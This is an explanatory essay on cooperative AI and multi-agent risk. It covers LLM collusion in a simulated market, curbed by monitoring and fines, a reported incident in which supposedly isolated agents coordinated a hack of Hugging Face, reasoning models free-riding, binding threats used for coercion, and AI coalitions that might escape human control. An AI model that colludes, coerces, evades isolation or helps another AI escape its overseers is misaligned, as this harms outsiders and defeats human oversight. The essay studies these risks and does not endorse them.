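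Willis and colleagues present these results as signs of risk rather than predictions. Their agents could not talk or revise their strategies, and the agents' users cared only about payoffs. Talking might help, given what Piatti and colleagues found, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In its version of GovSim, agents who could write their own laws drafted some that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Those votes were not necessarily selfish, because some of the laws would have expelled members, and in the harshest setting fishing alone could not support all five agents.

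### Collusion in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied a market in which two companies sell the same two goods. In the earlier experiment they set out to replicate, a company's cost per unit was either 40 or 50, and the price of a good was 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. Suppose each company has the lower cost for a different good. A company acting independently maximizes its profit on each good by making 100 minus its cost per unit minus half the other company's output of that good.

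When both companies follow this rule, the cheaper producer of each good makes 46.7 units and the other makes 26.7. Each good sells for 63.3, and each company earns 1,444 a round from the two goods together. If each company makes only the good it produces more cheaply, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800 a round. Dividing the market this way gains each company 356, while the buyers of each good lose the equivalent of 444. Either company could earn another 200 by also making 20 units of the other's good, so the division lasts only if neither does.

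The language models GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the companies, playing against copies of themselves and against each other in 90 runs under each of three sets of rules. They could not message each other, but they could see up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the companies specialised in and dominated separate goods than they would in the competitive equilibrium.

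| Rules | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. When GPT-5 Mini played against itself, the average grade even rose, from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the grade for all six pairings of models.

Under the third set of rules, a program checked the public record for signs of collusion and could issue a warning, then a fine, then a suspension from the market. Companies that changed course could recover their good standing. The aim was to make collusion unprofitable even for agents that care only about money. If *p* is the chance of a penalty and *S* is its cost, this requires

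*p* × *S* ≥ the gain from colluding.

The lowest fine was 35% of a round's profit, or 630 for a company earning 1,800. If the company gains 356 from colluding, that fine alone deters collusion when the chance of paying it is at least about 56%.

The threat of penalties was rarely enough on its own. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty. The study is good evidence that enforcement changes behaviour when a written ban does not. It is weaker evidence that buyers would be better off, because the grades measured the same two things the program penalised, specialisation and market dominance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge the risk that agents could learn to avoid both while keeping prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that drop.

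### Seven risk factors

The three failures describe outcomes. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to them:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another needs to know, such as the true condition of a used car.
- Network effects: small changes in the agents, or in the links between them, can greatly change how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training and competition can favour agents with harmful traits, such as aggression or dishonesty.
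- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to each other can enter feedback loops, as the two textbook sellers did.
- Commitment and trust: agents miss joint gains when they can't make credible promises, while the power to make binding threats brings dangers of its own.
- Emergent agency: a group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: large numbers of connected agents create new threats and new weak points.

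Network effects can turn a small fault in one model into a large fault in a chain of them. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as one for teenagers, working each time from the previous version. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to less than 60% by the eighth rewrite.

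This can happen even if each step loses only a little. If each rewrite loses 6% of the remaining facts, about 59% of the answers will be right after eight rewrites, although a test of the first rewrite alone would show 90%. The loss builds up because no model in the chain goes back to the original article. The experiment measures lost information as well as falsehood, since a wrong answer could mean that a rewrite dropped a fact rather than changed it. Newer models would probably lose less at each step, but any steady loss still compounds over a long chain.

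Emergent agency arises when a group has abilities or goals that its individual members lack. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Similarly, machine learning designers can combine a component that acts without looking ahead with one that only judges its actions, and the two can learn to plan together even though neither plans alone. Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a group when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For example, a social network's moderation bots might together push users' politics in one direction even if each bot only filters posts. As of early 2025, the researchers knew of no case in which agents based on language models had shown collective agency, or in which collective agency of any kind posed an obvious risk.

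A possible case of collusion among AI agents emerged in 2026. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and joined in a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents worked together towards goals that none could have achieved alone.

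Of the three failures, the incident most resembles collusion, because the agents cooperated when they should not have and harmed an outsider. But collusion usually involves rivals, such as the petrol stations, whose competition protects others. These agents all came from one company, and the safeguard that failed was their isolation. The incident also looks like emergent agency, at least in that a new ability emerged. It is weaker evidence of an emergent goal, since each agent may have had the same goal from the start.

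### What the Cooperative AI Foundation funds

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published Hammond and colleagues' report, started with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. Allan Dafoe, who was lead author on the 2020 research agenda, is a trustee of the foundation.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, a call for proposals, gave priority to understanding and evaluating the capabilities and propensities that matter for cooperation. The foundation generally does not fund work on aligning one agent with one person. It also told applicants that projects in which all the agents share a goal would be much less likely to score well, because it believes the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives. It gave coordination between self-driving cars as an example of an application that was too narrow.

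Its list of grants up to December 2024 reflects this focus on conflict. Vincent Conitzer received $500,000 to set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies the decision theory and game theory behind cooperation between machines. Max Kleiman-Weiner, one of GovSim's creators, received $293,574 to study how self-interested agents develop norms for sharing resources, partly by extending GovSim. Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman received $347,424 to develop measures of how well AI agents cooperate when their interests partly conflict. None of the 12 listed grants has collusion as its stated subject.

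In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced a joint programme with a wider scope. (ARIA is a British government research funder.) The programme offered grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million in four priority areas: realistic test environments; the science of agent networks; infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment; and the oversight of agents in use. The partners expected to name the winners in autumn 2026, but they seem not to have done so publicly by early December.

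The new call fills some of the gaps in the earlier grants. Research on agent networks would cover how facts are gradually lost along a chain of agents and what abilities emerge in groups. Work on oversight could help detect collusion, although the announcement does not mention collusion by name. The call is for work on agents that several different parties have deployed, so miscoordination among agents with a single owner still gets little attention, and incidents like the one in July, in which all the agents were OpenAI's, are left out.

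## Cooperative dispositions and the problem of harmful cooperation

An agent can use the same skill to help others or to harm them. Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a manufacturer and can use a service that makes its announcements binding. A part costs a supplier 4 to make and is worth 10 to the manufacturer, but the supplier won't start work without a guarantee of payment. The agent binds itself to pay 7 on delivery, and each side gains 3.

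The agent could instead bind itself to post false reviews of the supplier unless the supplier pays it 5. Carrying out the threat would cost the agent 1 and the supplier 8. Without the service, the supplier could ignore the threat, because the agent would gain nothing by carrying it out. But because the service makes the threat binding, the supplier does better to pay. The agent gains 5, the supplier loses 5, and together they are no better off.

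The agent has the same cooperative capability in both cases, but its cooperative disposition, or tendency to choose cooperation, differs. In a post from their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) give the examples of helping strangers, returning help, and caring intrinsically about whether others achieve their goals.

Caring about others can remove a social dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, a lone defector gets 1.5, a lone cooperator gets −0.5, and mutual defection gives both players 0. Suppose an agent also values each unit the other player receives at *w* units of its own. If the other player cooperates, the agent's total is 1 + *w* for cooperating and 1.5 − 0.5*w* for defecting. If the other player defects, it is −0.5 + 1.5*w* for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when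 *w* is above 1/3, so it becomes the dominant strategy. This approach changes what the agent wants, whereas Dafoe and colleagues take agents' basic preferences as given.

Hendrycks's lecture discusses "morality as cooperation", the view that moral rules are solutions to cooperation problems people have repeatedly faced. For example, the duty to return a favour supports repeated exchange, and blaming cheats makes reputation work. *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, an independent forum essay, extends the idea to all intelligent agents, arguing that a group that can benefit from cooperation will have to work out rules for it. But agents that make rules for their mutual benefit have no need to include anyone who can't benefit them.

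### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

If a cooperative disposition came automatically with greater intelligence, developers would not need to work on it separately. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether it does by comparing models that reason at length before answering with models that don't. In one game, four players each had 100 points to keep or pay into a common fund that worked like the one described earlier. The prompt did not tell the models what to aim for. The table shows how often the models contributed in 100 trials.

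| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

Some of these pairs may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason step by step. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. In one trial, the steps it wrote for itself ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest", which the prompt had not asked for.

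When the game lasted ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. A user who wanted the higher-earning model would therefore pick o1, even though groups with more o1 agents earned less.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a more mixed pattern. In each of 15 rounds, agents had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and they could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B, a model without built-in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini contributed more when set to reason more, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 12.6 at the highest.

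Despite that generosity, o3-mini's average payoff fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, less than the 40 that each agent would get if nobody contributed. At the highest setting, its ratio of punishments to rewards was much higher, and each punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

Among newer models, reasoning no longer separates those that defect from those that cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash consistently defected in single games with its reasoning on or off, while the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time. They suggest that newer models may have learned to defect by training on text that reasoning models wrote. However, these models were told to maximise their own points, so the result doesn't show what they would choose without instructions.

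Some models still lean towards cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), newer models wrote strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt showed a cooperative bias. Repeated play can make cooperation the better strategy even for a selfish player, so the bias need not reflect a cooperative disposition. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several open-source models cooperated more than people do and, unlike people, barely adjusted when their partners kept changing.

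Reasoning may make a model better at pursuing whatever it treats as its goal, which would explain most of these results. Without instructions, many reasoning models seem to treat their own score as the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception, which suggests that training can preserve a cooperative disposition. But developers can't assume that more capable models will have one.

### How cooperative skills cause harm

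Dafoe and colleagues describe three ways in which work on cooperation could backfire. One is exclusion, where cooperation benefits the participants but sometimes harms outsiders. Cryptocurrencies and the reputation systems of dark-web markets help criminals trust one another, and greater unity within one country can endanger its rivals. Collusion between companies is another example.

Another harm is coercion, the use of threats or force to get something from someone. All four cooperative capabilities can make an agent better at it. Knowing what people want helps an agent find their weaknesses, and an agent that has learned to sound honest can lie more convincingly. Commitment makes threats credible, as in the supplier example. Understanding institutions can help a ruler secure obedience.

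Cooperation often depends on punishment, so building agents that cannot coerce anyone would be a flawed remedy. A contract works because each party accepts a penalty for breaking it. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum, likewise points out that social norms collapse if nobody can punish those who break them. It adds that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion, so a developer cannot simply train for one and filter out the other.

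*Back-fire Risks* recommends "differential technology development", which means developing what makes a technology safer before developing what makes it more dangerous. It acknowledges that it is not yet clear what this would mean for cooperative AI.

### Is more cooperative skill good on balance?

Dafoe and colleagues start from the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to make people better off overall. They offer three reasons.

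The most direct argument is that cooperation, by definition, benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. Dafoe and colleagues think the benefits will often outweigh the harm if the gains in cooperative skill are widely shared. The simulated market described earlier shows why that condition matters. When the two companies divide the market, they gain 712 a round between them, but buyers lose 888. If the buyers could cooperate too, they could offer each company 400 a round to keep competing. Each company would then earn 1,844 instead of 1,800, and the buyers would be 88 better off than under the divided market. Such a deal would be harder to arrange in real markets, which can have thousands of buyers, because each buyer would rather let the others pay.

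Dafoe and colleagues also expect gains in cooperative skill to add up, while gains in coercive skill cancel out, just as two chess players who train equally hard gain little advantage over each other. They concede that this argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, pointing out that the world has not seen more destruction since nuclear weapons were invented.

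Coercive skills do not always cancel out when both sides have them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers who can both commit to going straight may crash. Deterrence has also nearly failed, and Hendrycks and Woodside count the Cuban Missile Crisis among the times humanity came closest to global catastrophe. Finally, coercive skills cancel out only between equals, and a person would not be the equal of a much more capable AI.

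The last reason is historical. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and then states, so larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones. But a group can succeed by conquering its neighbours, so its success is weak evidence that people in general are better off. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think competition between groups plausibly drove all these transitions. The record also contains no case in which some of the cooperators were far more capable than the rest.

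The hypothesis is therefore most plausible when everyone affected gains skill at a similar rate, and least plausible when AI agents gain it much faster than the people they deal with.

Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether some skills favour cooperation over coercion. One candidate is cheap talk, because a listener who loses by it can stop listening. Another is a contract that requires every party's consent, unlike a commitment that one agent makes alone. Limiting agents to these tools would have protected the supplier from the threat but would not protect customers from a cartel. Two companies that want to divide a market would welcome both cheap talk and an enforceable contract, and their customers would have no say in either.

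### Dispositions that do not help a closed group

Research on cooperation can create collusion externalities by also making collusion easier. To avoid this, Hendrycks and Woodside favour dispositions that are useless to a closed group. Collusion takes place among a specific set of members and often depends on secrecy and lies, whereas cooperation suits large groups that newcomers can join and usually benefits from openness. An agent that likes to help strangers makes a poor cartel member because the cartel's victims are strangers too. An honest agent is also a poor member, since it would reveal the cartel if someone asked the right question.

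Some of the dispositions proposed for cooperative AI could also support harmful cooperation. An agent that returns help may also withdraw it from anyone who stops helping, and this kind of retaliation could keep petrol prices high by deterring sellers from undercutting each other.

A tendency to cooperate with similar agents is riskier still, and there is evidence that current models have it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the models were told how similar they were to the other player, six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, while GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. The models' stated reasons were mostly selfish, based on the expectation that a similar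 player would make the same choice.

Kundu and colleagues see this as a way to solve social dilemmas, which works when it harms nobody outside the game. But it could also help similar pricing agents cooperate against customers. When the models read each other's reasoning and judged how similar it was to their own, they consistently rated the similarity high, though they would probably rate people as less similar.

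Even a disposition to help strangers has drawbacks. Selfish agents can exploit agents that have it, as o1 exploited GPT-4o, and companies may then prefer agents that lack it. An agent that helps strangers could also help another AI escape its overseers.

Hendrycks and Woodside scored their research areas with one to three dots. These are the scores for the three systemic safety areas.

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
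|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Better decision-making | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Of the three, they considered cooperative AI the most targeted at reducing existential risk from AI. They wrote that few researchers worked on it and that meaningful research on several agents making sequences of decisions was especially difficult. A reader questioned the neglectedness score, noting that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone, and asked which of them, if any, help reduce existential risk.

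Both sides may be right, because there are thousands of papers on how agents learn together, but few of them may be about restraining dangerous agents. The tractability score looks more dated, because researchers once had to build agents for each game but can now describe a game to a language model in a prompt. Most of the experiments above worked this way.

### Could cooperating AIs restrain a power-seeking one?

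Hendrycks and Woodside rated the area's importance so highly partly because they think cooperating AIs could hold a dangerous one in check. Their argument has four premises:

1. There will be many capable AI agents with different goals, not just one.
2. No power-seeking AI will be more powerful than all the others combined.
3. The others will be able to coordinate against it.
4. Enough of them will choose to do so.

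Hendrycks and Woodside support the first premise by arguing that groups often make better decisions than individuals, and that few agents would willingly hand all control to one central system. They support the second by pointing out that the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world. Governments could also track and regulate AI chips so that no single AI gets too far ahead. But Hendrycks and Woodside concede that power is increasingly concentrated at the top, and that a small advantage can grow into a very large one in some settings.

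Cooperative capabilities support the third premise, and cooperative dispositions support the fourth. Suppose ten AIs have one unit of power each and a power-seeking AI has six. At least seven of the ten must act together to outweigh it, but each would prefer that others take the risk. Li and Shirado tested a small version of this problem, in which a model watched one player take points from another and could give up some of its own points to punish the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials, while o1, a reasoning model, did so in 59%. However, DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its non-reasoning counterpart.

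In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) develops the coalition into an institution called an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state with a monopoly on legitimate force. Its members would give up some of their power in exchange for protection and order. The idea is modeled on how human groups band together against would-be tyrants. Hendrycks argues that laws mean little without someone to enforce them, and that developers should build the infrastructure for open cooperation among AIs early. The internet's designers, by contrast, left security until later, and engineers have been patching it for decades.

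One worry about this plan is that connected systems can fail together. Suppose each of the ten AIs has a 10% chance of failing when needed, and the coalition falls short if four or more fail. The chance of falling short is about 1.3% if the AIs fail independently, but 10% if all ten run on the same model and share the same flaw. Hendrycks and Woodside list the related criticism that cooperation creates more connections, through which failures spread faster and become more extreme.

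Another worry is that AIs will prefer to cooperate with each other rather than with people. *Cooperation*, a section of Hendrycks's textbook, points out that people may take much longer than AIs to return a favour. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation can last if a payoff in the next round is worth at least a third as much as the same payoff now. Suppose an AI values a payoff one minute away at 0.8 of its present value. Cooperation can then last with another AI that responds within a minute. But if its partner is a person who takes ten minutes, the next payoff is worth only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, of its present value, which is too little for cooperation to last. Hendrycks adds that far more capable AIs might gain little from cooperating with people, however quickly people respond, much as people rarely bother to cooperate with ravens.

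The coalition might also escape human authority, since a group strong enough to restrain the most powerful AI could probably overpower people too. Hendrycks acknowledges that helping AIs to cooperate would be catastrophic if they then colluded against humans, and concludes that the Leviathan must depend on people in some way. Corals depend on the algae they shelter, which give them up to 90% of the organic material the algae produce. Developers might create a similar dependence by designing AIs that function properly only if people are doing well. But Hendrycks expects evolutionary pressure to favour AIs that find a way around this dependence, so he regards it as a short-term measure.

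Hendrycks still thinks a group of AIs with differing goals could plausibly be less dangerous than a single powerful one. That depends on how their goals differ, because AIs that disagree about almost everything could still agree that human oversight gets in their way.
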